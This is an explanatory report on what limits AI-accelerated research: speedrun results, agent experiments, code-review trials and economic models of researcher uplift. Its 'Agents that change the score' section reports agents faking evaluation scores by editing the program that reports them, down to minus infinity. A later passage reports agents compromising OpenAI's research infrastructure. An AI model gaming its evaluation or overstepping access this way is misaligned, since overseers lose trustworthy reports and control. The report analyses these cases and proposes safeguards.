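The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, these records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

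Most of the 31-fold speedup came from fairly simple changes. METR rated each idea by how hard it would have been to think of, and the shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21x of the 31x. One record was 30% faster mainly because its author had switched to a newly released software library. Ideas that contributors imported from elsewhere multiplied the speed by 6.7, ideas they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6.

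Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four was a deep idea, but METR found them similar to recent human contributions. It considers four records too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Anyone who tried to improve that setting during those months would have seen no effect and could have rejected a good idea.

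The leaderboard leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a yield. An agent that succeeded on its tenth try looks the same as one that needed 10,000, although the second may have been limited by compute or by the quality of its ideas. In a July note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI contributions to such problems are generally biased towards successes. The leaderboard also leaves out people's failures. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work.

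### What complete logs show

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) includes the failed attempts. The company, which trains AI models, gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimiser (the method for adjusting a model's parameters during training) and related settings. The aim was to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

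According to the logs, the agents tried an optimiser called SOAP in the first round and dropped it, probably wrongly. They didn't always adjust basic settings, such as the learning rate, before judging a new method, and Codex sometimes stopped runs before the end of their schedule. By the third round, both agents' best versions included a form of SOAP. A log that only sorted methods into better and worse would have listed SOAP as worse after the first round, although the test was too weak to establish that.

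Some of the changes the agents kept made their results worse. The agents tended to add new parts without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Claude Code removed parts one at a time and retuned some settings, its result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human baseline. A company that counts adopted changes should also test them together and try removing the older ones, because a change that helps on its own may stop helping once another change has solved the same problem.

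More test capacity alone would not have fixed all of this. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and none of the resulting ideas beat the baseline. This suggests that the ideas were poor, although weak tests may have hidden some good ones. Newer models have since done much better. In Prime Intellect's August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 and the human record of 2,600.

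### Gains that depend on scale

An improvement to a small model may do nothing for a large one. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, and METR warns that training it probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion. But some gains carry over. Muon, an optimiser that originated in the speedrun, was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Anthropic reports a less successful case, in which its agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with about 23% for two human researchers, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company releases.

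Small tests can also reject ideas that would have helped in larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes research on advances from 2012 to 2023, which found that new algorithms saved proportionally more compute as models grew. A change that saves 0.2% in a small model and 5% in a large one could easily be rejected. To find such changes, a laboratory would have to retest some of its rejected ideas at a larger scale. Each of these tests would use far more compute, so the laboratory could run fewer of them. A shortage of compute could therefore be causing it to miss improvements that its records never marked as promising.

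### Agents that change the score

Agents sometimes improve the score without improving the model. In another of Saponati's experiments, the evaluator always returned the same number. The agents weren't allowed to edit it, but they could edit the training program that reported its result. GPT-5.5 sometimes noticed the fault within five experiments, while GPT-5.3-Codex usually took at least twenty. Both tried to repair it and eventually wrote in lower scores themselves, which the loop accepted as improvements. GPT-5.5 reported zero, then negative numbers, and finally minus infinity.

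GPT-5.5 then returned to ordinary experiments, noting that nothing could improve the score further. The cheating had raised the recorded yield, but it also guaranteed that the loop would reject every real improvement from then on. Even in the experiments with a working evaluator, agents that had more changes accepted didn't necessarily end up with better models.

A laboratory can guard against this by calculating the final score with a separate program that the agent can't alter. It should also use data that wasn't used to choose the changes, because even without cheating, hundreds of experiments on the same test data can favour changes that happen to suit that data.

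### Code that passes its tests but isn't merged

Many unmerged changes that have passed their tests may not be ready to merge, so a growing stock of them doesn't necessarily mean that review is the bottleneck. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written bug fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have merged only about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. Some fixes had poor code quality, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

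The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* introduces a more recent benchmark that tests directly whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers.

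METR's study also included two small audits of rejections. In one, maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted 68%. In the other, they reviewed fixes that automated tests had rejected for 27 bugs, and found a valid fix for one of the bugs. The first audit measures the share of good changes that reviewers sent back, while the second measures the share of bugs for which the tests had rejected a good fix.

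The reviewers in the first audit could ask for corrections but not permanently reject a change. On average, they rated the 47 changes as 90% of the way to being ready. They also lacked their usual automated checks. Even so, one reviewer's decision seems to be a noisy test, much like one short training run. Automated tests may also be less reliable elsewhere, since OpenAI points out that tests written for one solution can wrongly reject others that work.

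Studies of agents' rejected pull requests on GitHub find that many were rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 353 by hand. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7%, and 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity. The other 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, classified 562 rejected pull requests and found the following main reasons.

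| Reason | Pull requests | Pile |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 | Unmerged, if the change was good |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | None, since the project already had the improvement |
| Failed build or tests | 99 | Worse, unless the tests were at fault |
| Incorrect solution | 19 | Worse |

The 228 pull requests without a response suggest a shortage of reviewers, but nobody checked how many were worth merging. The two studies used the same collection of pull requests, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, however, cites a study in which code that didn't work was the main problem among rejected pull requests that had review comments.

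Adding reviewers won't always be the best remedy. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that agents submitted all the pull requests in its sample that were rejected for their size. Agents could split such changes into smaller ones before submitting them. Explicit distrust of AI-written code appeared in only 0.2% of agents' pull requests.

For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours sorting 326 rejected pull requests by hand, or about 18 minutes each. At that pace, 10,000 would take more than 3,000 hours, so a large company would have to sort a sample or use an AI classifier that people had checked.

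### Ideas nobody has tried

Anthropic says its employees have far more ideas for work outside engineering than they can pursue. These include initiatives, tools and simulations, so only some of them may be ways to improve a model. The company doesn't say how many ideas there are, how good they are, or whether employees lack the compute or the time to pursue them.

A company could judge its surplus of untried ideas by testing a random sample, as it could with a queue of jobs waiting for chips, and comparing the results with those of the ideas it would normally choose. Suppose it tests 200 ideas chosen the usual way and adopts 20. If it adopts only 2 of 200 random ones, its selection works well and the surplus is mostly harmless. If it adopts 18, its selection adds almost nothing, and the company may need a better way of ranking ideas.

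In Prime Intellect's experiment, the agents left good ideas untried while compute was unused. Codex tried one improvement to the optimiser and took another 74 hours to try a closely related one. Claude Code discovered a third only after people restarted the agent, and that improvement became part of its best result. Neither agent reliably checked for new public proposals after starting. What the agents chose to try seems to have mattered more here than a shortage of chips.

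AI may get better at making these choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge that knew how the session ended preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

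### When attempts become cheap

A large number of rejected candidates may, on its own, show only that testing them has become easier. Suppose a laboratory used to test 100 candidates a month and adopt 10, and with agents it now tests 1,000 and adopts 20. Its yield has fallen from 10% to 2% and its monthly rejects have risen from 90 to 980, but it is improving its models twice as fast, provided the new improvements are as valuable as the old ones.

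The amount of compute the extra tests used matters more than their number. If agents made each test so small that total compute stayed the same, the laboratory doubled its progress per chip-hour. If it used ten times as much compute, it now gets 80% fewer improvements per chip-hour and may benefit more from better ideas than from more chips.

An audit would also show how many of the rejects were real gains, which can differ widely even when the number of rejects is the same. If 1% of the 980 rejects were real gains, the laboratory would be missing about ten improvements a month, half as many as it adopts. If 0.1% were, it would be missing about one. Attempts that take almost no resources to make can still take up a lot of reviewers' time. If each of the 900 additional candidates needs five minutes of review, they add 75 hours of review a month.

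## Experiments and sudden changes that test where the limit is

Auditing rejected candidates shows how many improvements a laboratory missed, but not how many more it would adopt with extra chips or reviewers. The most direct way to find that out is to run the marginal test in practice, by changing the capacity of one stage and counting the improvements adopted at the end of the loop. Companies rarely do this on purpose. Outages, safety restrictions and new models sometimes change a stage's capacity, but other things tend to change at the same time.

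### Designing a capacity experiment

Suppose a company with 24 research teams can afford more reviewers. If every team gets them in March and adoptions rise in April, the cause could just as well be a better coding model released in the same weeks. The company could instead put the teams in random order and give extra reviewers to six more teams each month, so that all 24 have them by the fourth month. In each of the first three months, it can compare teams that have the extra reviewers with teams that are still waiting, and a new model would affect both groups. Managers may also find this easier to accept than a trial in which half of the teams never get extra reviewers.

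Compute is easier to move around than people. Every quarter, a lottery could give half the teams 50% more chip-hours while the others keep their normal budgets. The company would have to stop teams from lending each other chips, or the difference between the groups would shrink.

In either trial, the company should count useful adopted improvements, preferably ones that still hold up when retested some months later. Counting anything earlier in the loop can point to the wrong stage. The imaginary laboratory tests 25 candidates a day, of which 12.5 pass, but its reviewers can handle only 10. With a 20% larger cluster, it would complete 20% more experiments but adopt no more improvements, so counting experiments would wrongly suggest that compute is the bottleneck.

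Real improvements are rare, so the effect of a small change in capacity is hard to detect. If improvements arrive independently and at random, a trial needs about 1,650 improvements in the comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise. It needs only about 80 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% rise.

A big increase in capacity therefore makes a trial clearer, but it can also move the limit to another stage. If the imaginary laboratory doubled its reviewers, they could handle 20 candidates a day, but adoptions would rise only from 10 to 12.5 a day, because only 12.5 candidates pass their tests. The cluster would then be the limit. Dividing the 25% gain by the 100% increase in reviewers gives a value of 0.25 on the marginal test, although the value for a small increase is 1. The company could give some teams 10% more reviewers, some 25% and some 100%, to see where the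 gains stop.

Results from the first few weeks can also be misleading. In the simplest queueing model, a review team that receives 24 changes a day and can handle 25 has an average of 24 awaiting a decision. If its capacity rises to 29 a day, that average falls to about five. The team decides about 19 extra changes while the backlog shrinks, then returns to 24 a day, so people running a short trial could mistake a temporary increase for a lasting gain.

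Teams also affect each other. If the extra reviewers come from teams in the comparison group, those teams slow down and the trial exaggerates the benefit. Meta (2022) lists such network effects among the difficulties it had to overcome in its own code review experiments, and says it can randomise by clusters of users. It also tracks "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, which would fall if they sped up by approving changes without reading them.

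### Trials that shortened code review

Microsoft, Meta, Google and TATA 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, have all run trials of ways to speed up code review. Several shortened review times, but a shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean that teams complete more useful work, and none of the trials reported whether they did.

The largest reduction came from simple reminders. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) studied 12,356 overdue pull requests in 147 Microsoft repositories, randomly assigning each to get no reminder, a basic reminder, or a reminder that took recent activity into account and went to whoever needed to act next. Pull requests stayed open for an average of 197 hours without a reminder, 113 with the basic one and 78 with the more sophisticated one.

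Reminders don't add reviewing capacity, so much of the delay must have had another cause. In a separate sample of 200 pull requests open for at least two weeks, Maddila and colleagues found that 130 were waiting for their authors and 70 for reviewers. The trial may also overstate the gain, because a reviewer who answered a reminder may have put off another pull request, perhaps one in the group without reminders.

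Meta found a smaller effect when it tested reminders. The average time changes waited for reviewers fell by 7%, and the share that waited more than three days fell by 12%. Meta says that faster reviews make its engineers more productive, but its figures cover only the reviews. Meta also tried to spread the work more evenly by directing reviews away from its busiest reviewers, but a trial with 28,000 authors, described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), had mixed results.

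*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at TATA 1mg of an AI reviewer that commented on each pull request before any person looked at it. The researchers divided 721 pull requests into one group with the AI reviewer and two without it. The average review took 198 hours with the AI reviewer, and 240 and 278 hours without it. The 17% gap between 198 and 240 hours isn't very convincing, because the two groups without the AI reviewer differed by 16% despite identical treatment. The medians are better evidence, at about 25 minutes with the AI reviewer and 46 and 47 minutes without it.

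Google had less success with an automated reviewer that checked code against its style rules. In July 2023, it turned the tool on for about half of its developers, chosen at random. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in how long reviews took, the time developers actively spent on them or the number of rounds. But developers wrote code slightly faster, possibly because they had to look things up less often. A tool built for one stage can help another, which is another reason to measure the whole loop.

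Some evidence also comes from outside randomised trials. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that a pull request reviewed by GitHub's Copilot was about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment than one without such a review. Meta's RADAR system, which approves some changes without a human reviewer, originally considered only the safest 25% of changes under one of its policies. Meta then raised this to 50%, a large and sudden increase in review capacity. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60% of eligible changes, but they do not report the earlier rate or any effect on how much work teams completed.

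### When a coding model disappeared for 19 days

In June 2026, a US export control directive created an accidental test of the building stage by cutting off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had started using Fable 5 with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored about 11 percentage points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The 297 developers named Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension, under 1% during it and 27% after access returned.

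The suspension made hardly any difference to how often projects merged the developers' work. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers also submitted about as many pull requests without it, opening 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

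Hua also looked at developers who chose to upgrade when new Claude models came out. Across six upgrades, their number of merged pull requests per week rose 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is weaker evidence than the suspension because the developers chose whether to upgrade, but it covers the rate of completed work, which could not be measured reliably from the suspension data.

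These results suggest that the quality of the coding model wasn't limiting how much these developers merged. Independent review wasn't limiting it either, since in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who submitted the request also merged it 95% of the time, and the typical merge came less than half an hour after submission. The limit may have been the developers' own time, or the supply of tasks they wanted done. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly gave the models tasks that the older one could already handle.

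However, a merge count would miss some important benefits. A better model might have saved developers hours of checking or produced code that needed fewer repairs. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged, so the merge rate had little room to rise. The results might also differ in an AI company, where a stronger model could write experiments that the old one couldn't.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

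METR's 2025 trial is a well-known test of whether AI tools save time, though it is now dated. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, for $150 an hour. They described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

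METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals still included a 9% increase in time. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of that benefit.

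Part of the problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

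The other serious problem was that developers often ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but might make them even less willing to join.

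Even a perfect trial of this kind could not find the bottleneck in a research loop, because it measures how long each task takes rather than how many tasks are finished per hour. A developer working by hand might complete one task every two hours. With four agents working in parallel, each task might take three hours, but the developer would complete four in that time. The time per task would rise by 50%, while the rate would rise from 0.5 tasks an hour to 1.33. If a colleague can review only one task an hour, the rate of reviewed work is limited to one task an hour, and faster agents would not raise it.

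In METR's design, the same developer also does tasks both with and without AI, and the same reviewers may check both. If AI fills the review queue, both kinds of task wait longer, so comparing them will not reveal the delay. To detect it, a company would have to give AI to some whole teams and not others, assign separate reviewers to each group, and compare the groups' adopted improvements.

### OpenAI's summer of sudden changes

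OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, has data on the growth of agent use and on what happened when the company restricted some of its research. In the report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

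The headline figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures running time in units of eight hours. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each day a researcher works. Agents may spend some of that time waiting, as they did 87% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with four agents. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that scientific output grew by the same factor. OpenAI also found that someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

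In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of the company's coding agent, Codex, also increased, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too. If compute and experiments per person had both doubled, for example, the extra compute could explain the whole increase. The agents might also have split the work into smaller experiments.

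A new model may also have contributed. The median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed at around $150 into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers had both a better agent and more compute in August, and a simple comparison with earlier months can't separate the two effects.

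The clearest sign that a queue has eased comes from technical support. At OpenAI, researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. Agents had probably answered many of the questions instead.

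This saved work for the support staff, but it doesn't show how much research had been waiting for their answers. If researchers used to run other experiments while they waited, faster help might have added little. OpenAI could check whether adopted improvements increased more in the teams that had posted most often than in teams that had rarely needed help.

OpenAI's restrictions changed the loop more abruptly. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On August 7, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

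In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. These three percentages are enough to work out how an original 100 chips were split between Astra-class and other models.

| Model class | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
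| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Researchers clearly found other uses for most of the chips within a week. The other models gained 12.8 chips for the 15.1 that Astra lost. OpenAI concludes that compute remains "valuable and flexible" under new controls. The allocation data show that it was flexible, but they would be the same however valuable the replacement experiments were. If those experiments were 90% as valuable per chip as Astra's, the company lost the equivalent of 3.6 Astra chips because of the restriction. If they were 10% as valuable, it lost the equivalent of 13.8.

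The comparison also starts from an unusual period, July 20 to August 6, when most of the Astra-class chips were running tests of safety and security improvements. Some of the later fall may have happened because those tests ended.

The August figures also don't test whether compute was the bottleneck, since the total number of chips in use hardly changed. The July shutdown comes closer to a test because it cut the total compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI could compare how many improvements came from teams that depended on reinforcement learning and from teams that didn't, before and after the shutdown, but it has published only the allocation of chips. The number of experiments wouldn't be a good substitute for the number of improvements, because it reached its record in August, while the new restrictions were in force.

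### What more spending bought in the NanoGPT speedrun

Another way to study a limit is to keep adding money and see when it stops helping. METR did this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave six AI models the code behind the 78th record, 32 chips and up to $10,000 each to cover both the agent and its experiments. It then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, which is the budget below which the agent would achieve more improvement than human contributors for the same money, and above which it would achieve less.

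METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up, a cost that had stayed fairly stable while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their code.

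The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% speed-up cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The shape of the agents' curves is more informative. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000 but took five times as much extra spending.

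Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but the agents used much of that compute on minor variations, so the high share may not mean that they needed more. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of which combined different values of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, was a favourite. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up.

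Human contributors got much further than the agents with far fewer chips. Two of the most active each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and often used a single chip. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents also seem to have been limited by their ideas, though newer models may have better ones.

More chips made some difference. METR gave each agent 8 chips in earlier runs and 32 in later ones. With 32 chips and tools for running experiments in parallel, the agents waited less, spent their inference budget about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. METR describes these as informal observations and doesn't report how much of the final speed-up came from the extra chips.

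A randomised trial could separate the two limits by varying chips and ideas independently. Half of the runs would get 8 chips and half would get 32, and a random half of each group would also start with a list of promising ideas from human contributors. If the list helped at both sizes and the extra chips made no difference with or without it, ideas would be the bottleneck. If the chips helped only the agents that had the list, the laboratory would need to supply both. With five runs in each of the four groups and METR's limit of $10,000 per run, the trial would cost at most $200,000.

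## Estimates from total output: code, labour and compute

People outside an AI company can rarely run trials inside it, so they usually have to work from totals, such as the amount of code merged, the number of employees and spending on chips. To learn anything about a bottleneck from these totals, they have to assume how the inputs combine. Economists write such an assumption as a production function, a formula that relates the quantities of inputs to the output they produce.

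### Three ways that coding and other work can combine

Suppose a researcher divides the week between coding and everything else, such as choosing ideas, reading results and reviewing colleagues' work. Let *n* be the amount of code the researcher produces, *o* the amount of other work and *Y* the research output, all relative to their levels before AI, so that each starts at 1. Let *β* be the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. The sign ^ means "to the power of".

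- With a strict bottleneck, *Y* = min(*n*, *o*). Output follows the scarcer input, like the number of bicycles a shop can build from frames and pairs of wheels.
- In the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *n*^*β* × *o*^(1 − *β*). An extra 1% of code always adds about *β*% to output, however much code there already is.
- The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is *Y* = [*β* × *n*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) × *o*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. It includes the other two as special cases.

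The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, a researcher maximising output will raise the ratio of code to other work by about *σ*%. The CES function approaches the strict bottleneck as *σ* approaches 0, and becomes Cobb-Douglas when *σ* is 1. Economists call the inputs complements when *σ* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

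The gain in output depends heavily on the elasticity. For example, a researcher might work 40 hours a week, spend half of them coding, and use agents that make each hour of coding eight times as productive. With a strict bottleneck, extra code is useless without other work to match it, so the researcher cuts coding to 4.4 hours and spends 35.6 on other work. Code, other work and output all rise by a factor of 1.78, the same as under Amdahl's law. Under Cobb-Douglas, the researcher still codes for 20 hours and output rises by a factor of 2.83. If *σ* is 2, the researcher codes for 35.6 hours, spends 4.4 on other work, and output rises by a factor of 4.5.

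### What an eightfold rise in code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person as in the company's early years. Anthropic's June article gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one passage and 2024 in another. Anthropic also reports that the rate was constant from 2021 to 2024, so the average for those years would be about the same as the 2024 figure. But code per engineer was already rising in 2025, so eight times an average that included 2025 would be a larger increase. Anthropic also gives the figure once as an average and once for "the typical engineer", and these could differ a lot if a few people merge huge amounts.

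Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain it implies. Kwa measured researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output with compute held fixed. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as having everyone do all their work twice as fast. Kwa took 2021–2024 as the baseline and assumed that half of researchers' time went on coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to make the most progress.

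If *M* is the rise in code output, *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding and *U* is the uplift, then

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1)

*M* and *g* differ because people change how long they spend coding once it gets faster. Anthropic published *M*, which is 8, but not *g*. For each value of *σ*, Kwa therefore found the *g* that would produce eight times the code and used it to calculate the uplift. The last column of the table, added for comparison, applies the first formula with *g* = 8.

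| *σ* | Hourly speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time on coding afterwards | Implied uplift | Uplift if the hourly speed-up were 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | impossible | not applicable | not applicable | 1.78 |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
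| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

The implied uplift stays close to 2.8 because two effects nearly cancel. If code can easily replace other work, people spend more of their time coding, so a smaller hourly speed-up is enough to explain eight times the code. But each bit of speed-up is then worth more. Near *σ* = 1, raising *σ* by one unit changes the natural logarithm of *U* by roughly

*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]

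The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* ≈ 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is only 0.08, so changing *σ* by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%. This low sensitivity to *σ* is a coincidence, and it won't last if code output keeps growing. If merged code per person rose sixteenfold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would imply uplifts from 3.2 to 4.9.

The share of time spent on coding before AI matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Under Cobb-Douglas, raising the share from 30% to 70% would raise the uplift from 1.87 to 4.29.

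### Whether the figure rules out a strict bottleneck

The table's first row has no solution because a strict bottleneck in other work would cap the rise in code at a factor of 2. Even if coding took no time, researchers who spent the whole week on other work could only double it, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. In general, the cap is 1 ÷ (1 − *β*). Anthropic's figure is four times the cap of 2, so under this model coding and other work can't be perfect complements.

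Kwa also argues that *σ* is probably at least 0.5. A lower value would require an hourly speed-up of more than 23-fold and leave researchers coding for less than 17% of their time, both of which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its staff now spend their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, *σ* is probably near 1. *σ* could still be below 1, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes for research tasks in its model of AI progress.

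The weak point is the assumption that people write code only when it is worth their time. If they also merge code that adds nothing, the total can keep rising while something else limits research. If only a quarter of the code Anthropic now merges were useful, useful code would have doubled, which is the most that a strict bottleneck allows. If the bottleneck is outside coding, we should expect agents to write more code than the rest of the loop can use, so it seems risky to assume that they don't.

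### Wordy code, trivial code and badly spent time

Agents may speed up routine code far more than code in which a mistake would have serious consequences. In a second model, Kwa treats low-stakes and high-stakes code as complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If low-stakes code used to take half of coding time, producing eight times as much code requires speed-ups of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code, and the researcher uplift is 2.49. The estimate ranges from 2.33, if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time, to 2.66, if it took 30%.

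AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same were true at Anthropic, an eightfold rise in lines would be a 4.4-fold rise in comparable code. Combining this adjustment with the model of mixed code lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

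Kwa calls the 1.83 a "sketchy" estimate, and it comes from much older models. Kwa doubts that wordiness can explain more than about half of the eightfold rise. At Anthropic, code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times within two quarters. Newer models would have to be much wordier than older ones to account for that later rise, and Kwa has heard that they aren't. But Kwa adds that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could let it bloat further.

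Some of the new code may do something new but barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The CES model partly allows for this, because extra code is worth less and less when *σ* is low. The model also implies a minimum value for such work. If AI makes a trivial task 25 times faster and a sensible researcher chooses to do it, each hour the task would have taken by hand must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of the researcher's ordinary coding.

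But researchers may not divide their time sensibly, because writing code with agents can be fun and company policy may encourage it. They can also misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's trial did. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as uplift grows, whereas wordiness is more like a constant factor.

Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, gives these objections more weight. Rush suggests that the real increase may be closer to 2.5 times than 8 times if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Cobb-Douglas would then give an uplift of 1.58. There would also be almost no evidence left against a strict bottleneck, since the cap is 2.5 if coding used to take 60% of researchers' time.

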